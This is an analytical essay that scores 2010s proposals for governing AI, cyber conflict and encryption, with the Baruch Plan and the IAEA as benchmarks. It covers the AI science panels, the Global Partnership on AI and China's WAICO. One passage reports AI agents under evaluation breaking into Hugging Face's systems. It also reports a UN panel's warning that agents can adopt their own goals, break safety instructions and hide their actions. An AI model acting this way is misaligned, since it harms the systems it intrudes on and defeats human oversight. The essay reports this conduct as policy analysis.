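# How proposals of the 2010s for governing AI, cyber conflict and encryption turned out

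## What was proposed in the 2010s and how to score it

During the 2010s, governments, scholars and technology companies proposed ways to govern three things that existing law handled badly: artificial intelligence (AI), hacking between states, and encryption strong enough to keep out the police. Events drew attention to all three. Machine learning improved quickly after 2012, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In 2017 two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, disrupted hospitals and shipping firms in many countries, and Western governments blamed North Korea and Russia respectively. Encryption became a public dispute after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing the scale of its surveillance. WhatsApp and other services then adopted end-to-end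 encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the data.

The plans varied widely in ambition. Some people wanted a new international organisation, others a list of voluntary rules or a change in one country's law, and one company made promises about its own conduct. The table gives a leading example of each kind.

| Date | Who proposed it | What they asked for |
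|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The governments of France and Canada | An intergovernmental panel of scientists to assess AI, like the UN's panel on climate change |
| 2018 | Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, academics | An International AI Organisation to host talks and set standards |
| 2015 | The UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), from 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, such as sparing critical infrastructure in peacetime |
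| 2018 | Emmanuel Macron, president of France | The Paris Call: nine principles of cyber security for states, companies and civil groups to support |
| 2014 | James Comey, director of the FBI | A change in the law so that companies could hand over readable data when a court ordered it |
| 2018 | OpenAI, an AI laboratory | A charter for itself, with a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to building human-level AI |

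### Proposals, forecasts and pledges

A proposal describes what ought to exist, a forecast describes what will happen, and a pledge describes what its maker will do. People mix all three in a single text, and each needs its own test.

An older speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains a proposal, a pledge and a forecast. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as US delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan for the international control of atomic energy. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. He pledged that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate system of control was working. He also forecast, loosely, that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. The system of control never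 came into being, so the pledge went untested and was neither kept nor broken. Some of the AI laboratories' promises are conditional in the same way.

Whether a plan was wise is a separate question from whether it succeeded. Baruch took most of his plan from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator. The committee had concluded that inspectors could not keep nuclear energy peaceful if national governments went on running their own nuclear industries. States rejected the plan and later built roughly the kind of inspection system the committee had thought inadequate. In 1991, as Fischer recounts in *History of the IAEA*, the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme raised doubts about how much the inspections were worth. Those doubts supported the committee's conclusion, even though its plan had failed.

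A prediction can also be sound when the proposal is hardly serious. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which states would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, with controls to follow later. Anyone who predicted that the United States would refuse was right. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), historians believe Moscow wanted the propaganda and never expected acceptance.

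### Four questions, tried on the atom

A proposal can succeed on paper and fail everywhere else, so one verdict is too coarse. Four questions separate the stages:

- Did it form?
- Did it get the powers its authors asked for?
- Did the necessary members join?
- Did conduct change?

Each criterion is scored as met, partly met or not met. The test for whether something has formed depends on what was proposed. An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body that states set up by agreement, with its own members and secretariat. It forms when the agreement takes effect. Soft law consists of principles, norms and declarations that states or firms accept without legal obligation. It forms when they adopt the text, which is much easier to achieve.

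Baruch wanted the Authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, control the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Ownership would make violations easier to identify. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. Baruch also proposed penalties and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

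The commission adopted a report along these lines on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission answered to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Talks continued, but the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Authority was never formed, so it had no powers and lacked the member it most needed, the Soviet Union. States' conduct also moved away from the plan's aims. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of warheads at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The plan therefore scores "not met" on all four questions.

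The order of its steps was a major reason Baruch's plan failed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was running. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden US veto, since Washington could have walked away midway and lost little. Gromyko's proposal reversed the order. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also give reason to doubt that any order would have worked. They show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

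The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of a more modest proposal. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material, the fuel of reactors and bombs, to a common bank for peaceful use. He said he wanted to avoid the suspicion that came with any attempt at a complete system of worldwide inspection. The resulting agency kept a narrower form of inspection but not international ownership of the industry. Its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that matter to their task, but only for the Agency's own projects or where states have asked for safeguards. The Agency's board reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

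Its score is mixed:

- **Formation: met.** Eighty-one nations approved the Statute in October 1956, and it took effect the following July.
- **Powers: partly met.** Inspection survived, but the fuel bank, the centre of Eisenhower's idea, came to nothing. Fischer, who took part in negotiating the Statute, records that the Americans offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20.
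- **Members: met.** The Soviet Union, which had refused Baruch, joined along with the United States and Britain.
- **Conduct: partly met, and late.** Fischer judges the Agency essentially irrelevant to the arms race for nearly forty years. The US arsenal went from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

The last answer depends heavily on the date of scoring. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), cites a chronology from critics of the nuclear analogy. In their account, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Someone scoring the Agency in 1965, eight years after its founding, would have judged it a failure as a disarmament measure and seen little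 of its later use. Most of the proposals in the table are about eight years old in December 2026, so "not met" means not met so far, at least where a body exists and is still growing.

By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, regional treaties such as the one for Latin America, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, also addressed the same problem as the Agency. Scholars call such a set of overlapping bodies and agreements, with no single authority above them, a regime complex. The overlap makes the question about conduct harder to answer, since several of them may have contributed to the same change. Fischer himself attributes most countries' decisions to do without the bomb more to their own security needs than to any controls.

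### Putting numbers on forecasts

Forecasts with probabilities allow a stricter test. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Five forecasts at 80%, of which four come true, average 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

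Because the error is squared, a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest belief and gains nothing by sounding bolder. Suppose the real chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only when p equals q.

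A low score still doesn't prove insight. If, for illustration, new international bodies gained real powers one time in ten, a person who said 10% every time would average 0.09 without knowing anything about any of them. That one in ten would be the base rate, or how often events of a given kind happen. A forecaster shows skill by beating the base rate, which is harder than beating a forecast of 50% every time.

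Most authors in the 2010s gave neither probabilities nor deadlines, so the formula can rarely be applied. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, observed that research on accuracy had effectively been limited to well-defined events with numerical probabilities. They proposed a way to measure vaguer forecasts on the same scales and tried it on fourteen documents about complex political subjects.

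If a forecast gives no probability and the reader supplies one, the score depends on the reader. One reader may take "it is likely that" to mean 60% and another 85%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast's Brier score is 0.36 for the first reader and 0.72 for the second. Brier scores make sense only where the author gave a number. For a handful of statements by different people, a verdict in words is fairer: the forecast held, partly held, failed, or was too vague to judge.

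Some conventions follow from this:

- A forecast has to name an event that someone could check.
- Without a deadline, "this will happen" is unfulfilled until it happens, while "this will not happen" stands until it does.
- An "if" statement counts only when the condition has come about.
- Words such as "may" and "could" earn almost no credit, because nearly any outcome fits them.

Baruch's "several years" is an example of the last of these. The Soviet test came a little over three years after his speech, but two years or ten would have fit his wording about as well.

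### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how events turned out tend to overrate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The failure of the Baruch Plan is easy to misjudge in this way. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock to the decision-makers could have produced a different result. These two judgments are hard to reconcile, and the second is the better guide to method. It leads them to study what people knew and chose at each step and to give less weight to the outcome.

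Comparing each forecast with what informed people expected at the time guards against hindsight. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up with the US bomb project within four years. Fischer reports that many US officials, including General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, assumed the Soviet Union would need as many as 20. The Soviet test came just under five years after the Bush and Conant memo. The 20-year estimate looks foolish now, but it was respectable in Washington then, so Bush and Conant deserve more credit than they would if everyone had said four.

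Looking only at famous proposals also distorts the record. The Baruch Plan is the best remembered of at least half a dozen American schemes from 1944–46. In December 1945 US diplomats took a looser plan to Moscow, where the Soviet government agreed to set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission, provided it answered to the Security Council. Someone who knew only the Baruch Plan would conclude that Stalin refused everything, when he refused the Authority that plan proposed but accepted a commission with no power over him.

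The same could easily happen with the 2010s, so the table needs checking against a wider list. Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. The science panel fits the first model. The regulator is harder to place. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation fits the second, since they wanted it to start as an informal body using soft law, but other proposals in the review called for a global watchdog with the legal power to halt dangerous AI projects. A fair account of "an international regulator" has to cover both kinds of body.

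The table has no examples of the last three models. It omits, for instance, the "CERN for AI" proposed by the German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek, a joint laboratory modelled on Europe's particle physics centre. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts institutions into four models instead, and the table also lacks two of those, a body to spread access to advanced AI and a joint safety research project. The table mostly covers bodies that study or restrain a technology, so its record of which institutions form may not apply to bodies that build and share one.

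The review does not cover cyber conflict or encryption. It is also biased, because a search made in 2023 will mostly find those older ideas that later writers kept citing. Maas and Villalobos report that most of the proposals they read were vague about the specific attributes the new institution would need. If a proposal did not specify the institution's powers, there is no clear way to score whether those powers were granted.

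## An intergovernmental science panel for AI

The proposal for a science panel was clearer than most because it was modelled on an existing institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its scientists review the published literature and write long assessments, while governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the short summaries for policymakers. Several people in 2018 wanted an IPCC for AI, but they disagreed about which parts of it to copy. Much of the later argument was about how large a role governments should play.

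### The plan of 2018

Emmanuel Macron proposed the panel in March 2018, when he released France's national AI strategy. On 7 June he and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, signed a joint statement. According to *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, they wanted a study group of experts from government, industry and civil society that would become the global reference on AI. In December the two governments announced the group's mandate and name, the International Panel on AI.

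The Prime Minister of Canada published the panel's mandate, which was modest. The panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", run working groups, and follow the work of other bodies to find gaps. Scientists, companies, civil groups, international organisations and governments would take part. Possible themes included data privacy and the future of work. The mandate did not oblige governments to act on the panel's reports or reply to them.

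Under the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft from May 2019, governments would have made one commitment, which was to follow ten shared values in their own use of AI. These included human rights, democratic institutions, the free market and freedom of the press. The draft had no penalties, and participants could decide which values came first when two conflicted. China would have found the list hard to sign, so the panel was already likely to be less global than its model.

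Miailhe (2018), the co-founder of a think tank called The Future Society, made the fullest argument for the plan in *AI & Global Governance*. He feared that competition between companies and between states would lower standards of safety and ethics. He thought a large, interdisciplinary panel of scientists could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks" and so prepare the way for agreement wherever rivals had common ground. The panel would have no legal force, and rules would come separately from legislation and voluntary standards. He thought its reports could still matter because he saw the climate panel's work as the foundation of policies that led to the Paris Agreement of 2015.

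Miailhe also thought uncertainty would "inevitably" plague an AI panel, as it had the IPCC, which critics had faulted for stating its degree of certainty imprecisely and for letting value judgements into its assessments. He warned about grey literature, meaning reports that no journal has reviewed. Much of what people write about AI is grey literature, and he wanted the panel to sift it more carefully than the IPCC did.

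### From panel to partnership

The United States was the first to object to the panel. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the most detailed account of what followed. When France and Canada took the plan to the 2019 Biarritz summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, every member except the United States backed it. The two founders saw the panel partly as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

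The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration did not want the body associated with the climate panel, so the International Panel became the Global Partnership on AI. The administration also favoured putting it at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and basing it on the AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019.

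Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Partnership. According to Science Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, they said it would "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". An assessment panel like the IPCC tells governments what scientists know and how sure they are, whereas the Partnership was to help governments carry out policies they had already chosen. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed to co-chair its working group on responsible AI.

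In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Partnership would merge with its own AI work. Brookings blames three things for the disappointing four years:

- **Structure.** Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so two countries controlled the substance. Other members felt little ownership, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute.
- **Money.** Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had also let it be understood that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went. Brookings reckons that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
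- **Mission.** Experts joined in the belief that they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted from the outset that officials would do that, in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that the Partnership should supply practical tools.

Brookings treats the confusion about mission as the most fundamental problem, and the comparison with the OECD supports that. Over the same years, the OECD's experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying systems and a project to track AI incidents, all of which governments could use. The Partnership's experts produced, in Brookings' phrase, "a dearth of useful outputs". Brookings lists none of the Partnership's reports to support this judgement, and its essay welcomes the merger throughout. Still, its account of the cross purposes is specific enough to be convincing. At Biarritz, France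 had said the panel would have "a long-term role in proposing guidelines" for AI. That forecast failed because the other governments never gave the Partnership that role.

Brookings also defends the Partnership's record. Membership rose from 15 to 29, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the new members, at a time when international cooperation was getting harder. The merged body kept the Partnership's name, gained the OECD's regular dues and brought together 44 countries. This was a diplomatic achievement, but not the one the 2018 plan had aimed for, and China was never a member.

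### A report without an organisation

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the countries present commissioned a scientific report. The latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

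Its method is close to what Miailhe had asked for, since it synthesises existing research for governments and makes no rules. Its scope is narrower. It covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, and concentrates on capabilities, risks and safety, leaving out most of the social and economic themes in the Canadian and French mandate. It is not an organisation, has no treaty or charter, and will last as long as governments fund it.

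Bengio's group probably benefited from having only one document to write, whereas the Partnership had several working groups, two centres and no agreed purpose. Governments have at least paid attention to the report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session at which Bengio discussed the new edition with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. He named the rise of AI agents that work for long periods with little supervision as a key emerging risk. The discussion shows that officials know the report, but not that it changed a policy.

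### The UN Panel

A UN advisory body separately recommended a scientific panel in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, and that September member states promised one in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Talks on the details ran through much of 2025. Diplomats had reached their fifth reading of the draft by 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

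In 2025, the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest before and after appointment. The panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its work may not cover military AI. The resolution also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings.

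The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, although states did vote on the Panel's members. The United States could have forced a vote on the resolution. At the same sitting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

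Six months later, on 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members. The UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote.

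The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, a managing director at the state-owned Sberbank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, the Inquirer reported, as did Russia and China, although China was also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

Despite the American vote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists two members from the United States, as well as two from China. Members represent only themselves, so a government can reject the Panel while scientists from that country help write its reports.

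The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, to lead them. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the two describing their methods to the Assembly in June. Seven working groups drafted the text, every member could attend any group's meetings, and a small editorial team settled urgent questions. Ressa said agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, so governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

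The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel warned that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because good evidence about AI may arrive too late to use if they wait for it. It took that point from Bengio's other report, which it cites. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. The members said they could not yet draw confident conclusions on several large questions, including AI's effect on jobs and economy-wide productivity.

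This text seems to bear out Miailhe's two warnings. There is uncertainty throughout, and the references include company safety policies, a Google blog post and many preprints that had not been peer reviewed. This is partly because research on the newest systems rarely gets through peer review before newer ones replace them.

The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could reliably control such agents. Its members also thought that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide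 what they do.

### Who approves the text

The AI panel differs most from the climate panel in who approves the final text. At the IPCC, Geden (2025) explains, some of the authors and the member governments agree on the summaries for policymakers by consensus. The process is slow, and a single government can delay a sentence. But because governments have approved the agreed view themselves, they rarely question it afterwards in the UN's climate negotiations.

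Governments do not approve the UN Panel's findings, which the Panel describes as "not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year but cannot amend their report. The members aim for broad consensus, and none has to endorse every point. Governments keep some control through the Assembly, which appoints the members and may decide on the Panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027.

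In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested another design, in which an advisory council could change the wording of reports if two-thirds agreed to each amendment. The council would approve the final version by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This was meant to win political support. No single government could have blocked a sentence, as one can at the IPCC, but a two-thirds majority could have rewritten it.

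Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, which he describes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and contained no rules of procedure. The Panel's own chairs have to devise them, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states writes the rules.

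Oweke argues that a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can damage the other. Too much government involvement makes the science less credible, while too little leaves governments free to ignore it. The United Nations University (2025) brief on scientific panels, which surveys earlier cases, favors separating assessment from regulation to protect credibility, but this does not settle whether governments should approve an assessment.

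Independence from governments seems to have helped the Panel in its first year, at least on speed. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach within the same summer, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The Panel would hardly have managed that if governments had had to agree on each line. A power of approval probably would not have won over the United States either, since its delegate disputed the UN's competence in the whole subject. The drawbacks of independence will be clearer when a government dislikes a finding and can truthfully say that it never agreed to it.

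Independence from industry is harder to secure. Four of the 40 members work mainly for American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution also gave the Panel no budget of its own, so it relies on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. In June 2026 Bengio was still asking the Assembly to help pay for in-person meetings. In September Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. These ties do not show that money altered a finding, and the September brief was critical of OpenAI. But they show the risk of not having the guaranteed budget that Brookings recommended in 2024.

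A different complaint is that the Panel's neutrality is political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that its definition of AI, as systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who design and train them. Governments may then copy the omission into policy. He conceded that the report also traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and the members write at length about how few companies control the most capable models. The objection holds for the definition but is weaker against the report as a whole. Miailhe had recorded the same complaint about the IPCC, that value judgements enter an assessment through choices that look technical.

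### Scores after eight years

Either of two bodies could be considered the panel that Macron and Trudeau wanted. The International AI Safety Report uses a method close to that of such a panel, but it is not in the table because it is a publication rather than a standing body.

| Question | Global Partnership on AI | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Met, in 2020 | Met, in 2025 |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Partly met: it could issue reports, but governments kept policy advice for themselves | Partly met: it assesses AI on its own authority, but without military subjects or the government approval that gives IPCC summaries their weight |
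| Did the necessary members join? | Partly met: the United States joined, China did not | Partly met: China voted for it, the United States against, and scientists from both take part |
| Did conduct change? | Not met | Not met so far |

It is too early for a final judgment on the UN Panel, whose preliminary report came out only in July 2026 and whose first full report is due in May 2027. The IPCC, Miailhe's example, was founded 27 years before the Paris Agreement, which suggests a need for patience.

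The Partnership appeared a little over two years after Macron's speech in March 2018. The UN resolution came nearly seven and a half years after the speech, and the preliminary report more than eight. Almost all of that delay was political. After the resolution passed, the Panel took only ten months to find its members, meet and publish.

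## An international regulator for AI

A science panel can only inform governments, but some people in the late 2010s wanted an international body that would one day make rules. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) set out the most careful legal version of this idea. It proposed a regulatory agency called the International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would not bind anyone in its first years.

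### The 2018 proposal

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to prevent national AI laws from conflicting. One country's AI rules affect firms and people in others, so a company working in several countries could face incompatible rules. Governments tend to legislate at home first and start international talks only after finding that national law can't contain the problem, when each already has a law of its own to defend. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted the talks to begin earlier, because divergent policies "may be hard to rescind without political damage".

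They also had a theory about why international rules fail after governments agree to them. Influential domestic groups left out of the talks may block the law needed to carry out the deal. Negotiators who can't agree settle for vague wording, which each country then applies in its own way. Rules that strong states force on weak ones last only until the weak ones find a way to obstruct them. The proposal therefore called for involving officials, companies and academics from the start, with regular large consultations.

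They discussed legal form using a standard distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law is precise, creates legal obligations and has a third party to interpret and enforce it. Law gets softer as any of these features weakens. They compared hard and soft arrangements on six counts, including secrecy, the difficulty of reaching agreement and how much administration is needed. On most counts, they concluded that AI would probably need a strong body eventually but could only get a loose one now.

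The proposal leaned towards the view that a regulator with power to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better than one without, since states would have strong incentives to cheat. But AI also affects national security, and states would not hand over decisions about that. Consensus on such powers was "off the table" until governments agreed on the body's purpose, membership and subject.

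The proposed organisation would start informally, with few staff, and issue recommendations, guidelines and standards. One model was the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors write non-binding standards that national regulators then adopt. If support grew, the organisation could take on binding rules. The precedent for that was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 trade agreement that gradually turned into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The proposal left open whether AI would follow the same path, and noted that some informal bodies succeed because they stay informal.

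Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) relaxed the proposal further in a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published under the same title, accepting that an existing organisation could do the job. They mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI observatory and UNESCO as groups that might take it on or lead the discussion.

### A UN agency and a shared laboratory

A bolder plan went to the UN in February 2019. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, addressed a panel that the Secretary-General had set up under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. They wanted a well-funded regime for AI anchored in the UN, perhaps as a specialised agency like the World Health Organization. It could have three parts:

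- A coordinator would link the AI work of existing treaties and bodies and start new agreements where there were gaps, such as cyberwarfare and surveillance. The UN Environment Programme had done this for the ozone layer.
- An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast AI progress, with an assessment every three years. It would build on the French and Canadian plan and eventually cover weapons.
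- A UN AI Research Organisation would use government money to build AI for public purposes and do basic research on making it safer.

They also suggested that groups other than governments should have votes, as in the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside states.

The research organisation resembled an idea from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. In a New York Times essay in July 2017, he argued that university laboratories were too small for the big problems in AI and that companies concentrated on narrow, profitable ones. He proposed an international mission on the scale of CERN to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. Companies have since done that work, and they own most of the results.

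### The case against one central body

Three of the seven people behind the UN submission were more cautious a year later. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and other agreements to examine the advantages and drawbacks of a single body.

They found that a central body has several advantages. It has more influence. The WTO, for example, has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries that can't send delegates everywhere. Finally, it reduces contradictions between policies. For example, from 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three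 decades to fix that.

Against this they set four risks:

- **Slowness.** The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed a round of tariff cuts in eight months; the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91.
- **Capture.** A single institution gives lobbyists a single target. But they added that powerful actors can also capture a scattered system, since they can afford to send people to every meeting.
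- **Brittleness.** An institution built for one set of problems may not adapt to the next, and an ineffective one can stand in the way of something better.
- **Breadth against depth.** Strict rules keep countries out, and rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed centralised body with a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They predicted that "for now fragmentation will likely persist".

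### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The closest match to the 2018 proposal came from China. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is an independent intergovernmental organisation and, according to Caixin Global (2026), operates outside the UN system.

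SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the most useful account of WAICO's powers. A Council makes decisions and can admit observers and create working groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. WAICO's priorities are building up members' AI capacity through training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications group with many ex-Soviet members, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any power to bind members, inspect them or settle their disputes.

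By early August, SESEC counted 37 members: 16 in Asia, where it places Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had joined. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union had not. The members have about two-fifths of the world's population, and China accounts for over 40% of that. A Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's population and territory is too high on population.

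India's absence is the most notable, because many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies did join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments kept it out, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying out. Other countries came under pressure from Washington to choose sides. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, put the membership at 38 by 19 August.

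In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported (曹 and 孙 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A foreign ministry spokesman promised to keep working to launch the organisation and said that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. One ratification among 38 members is unlikely to bring the agreement into effect.

Experts disagree about the purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments from a Slovak think tank, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 sees it as a venue for making China's approach to AI governance seem normal, so that members promote that approach in more influential places. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the think tank, doubts that rule-making is the right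 place to start. The organization looks to her mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. The ministry's emphasis in November fits her view better, though the two views are compatible.

### The other forums

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member may take part, so it could include far more countries than the Shanghai organisation, but it can't make rules.

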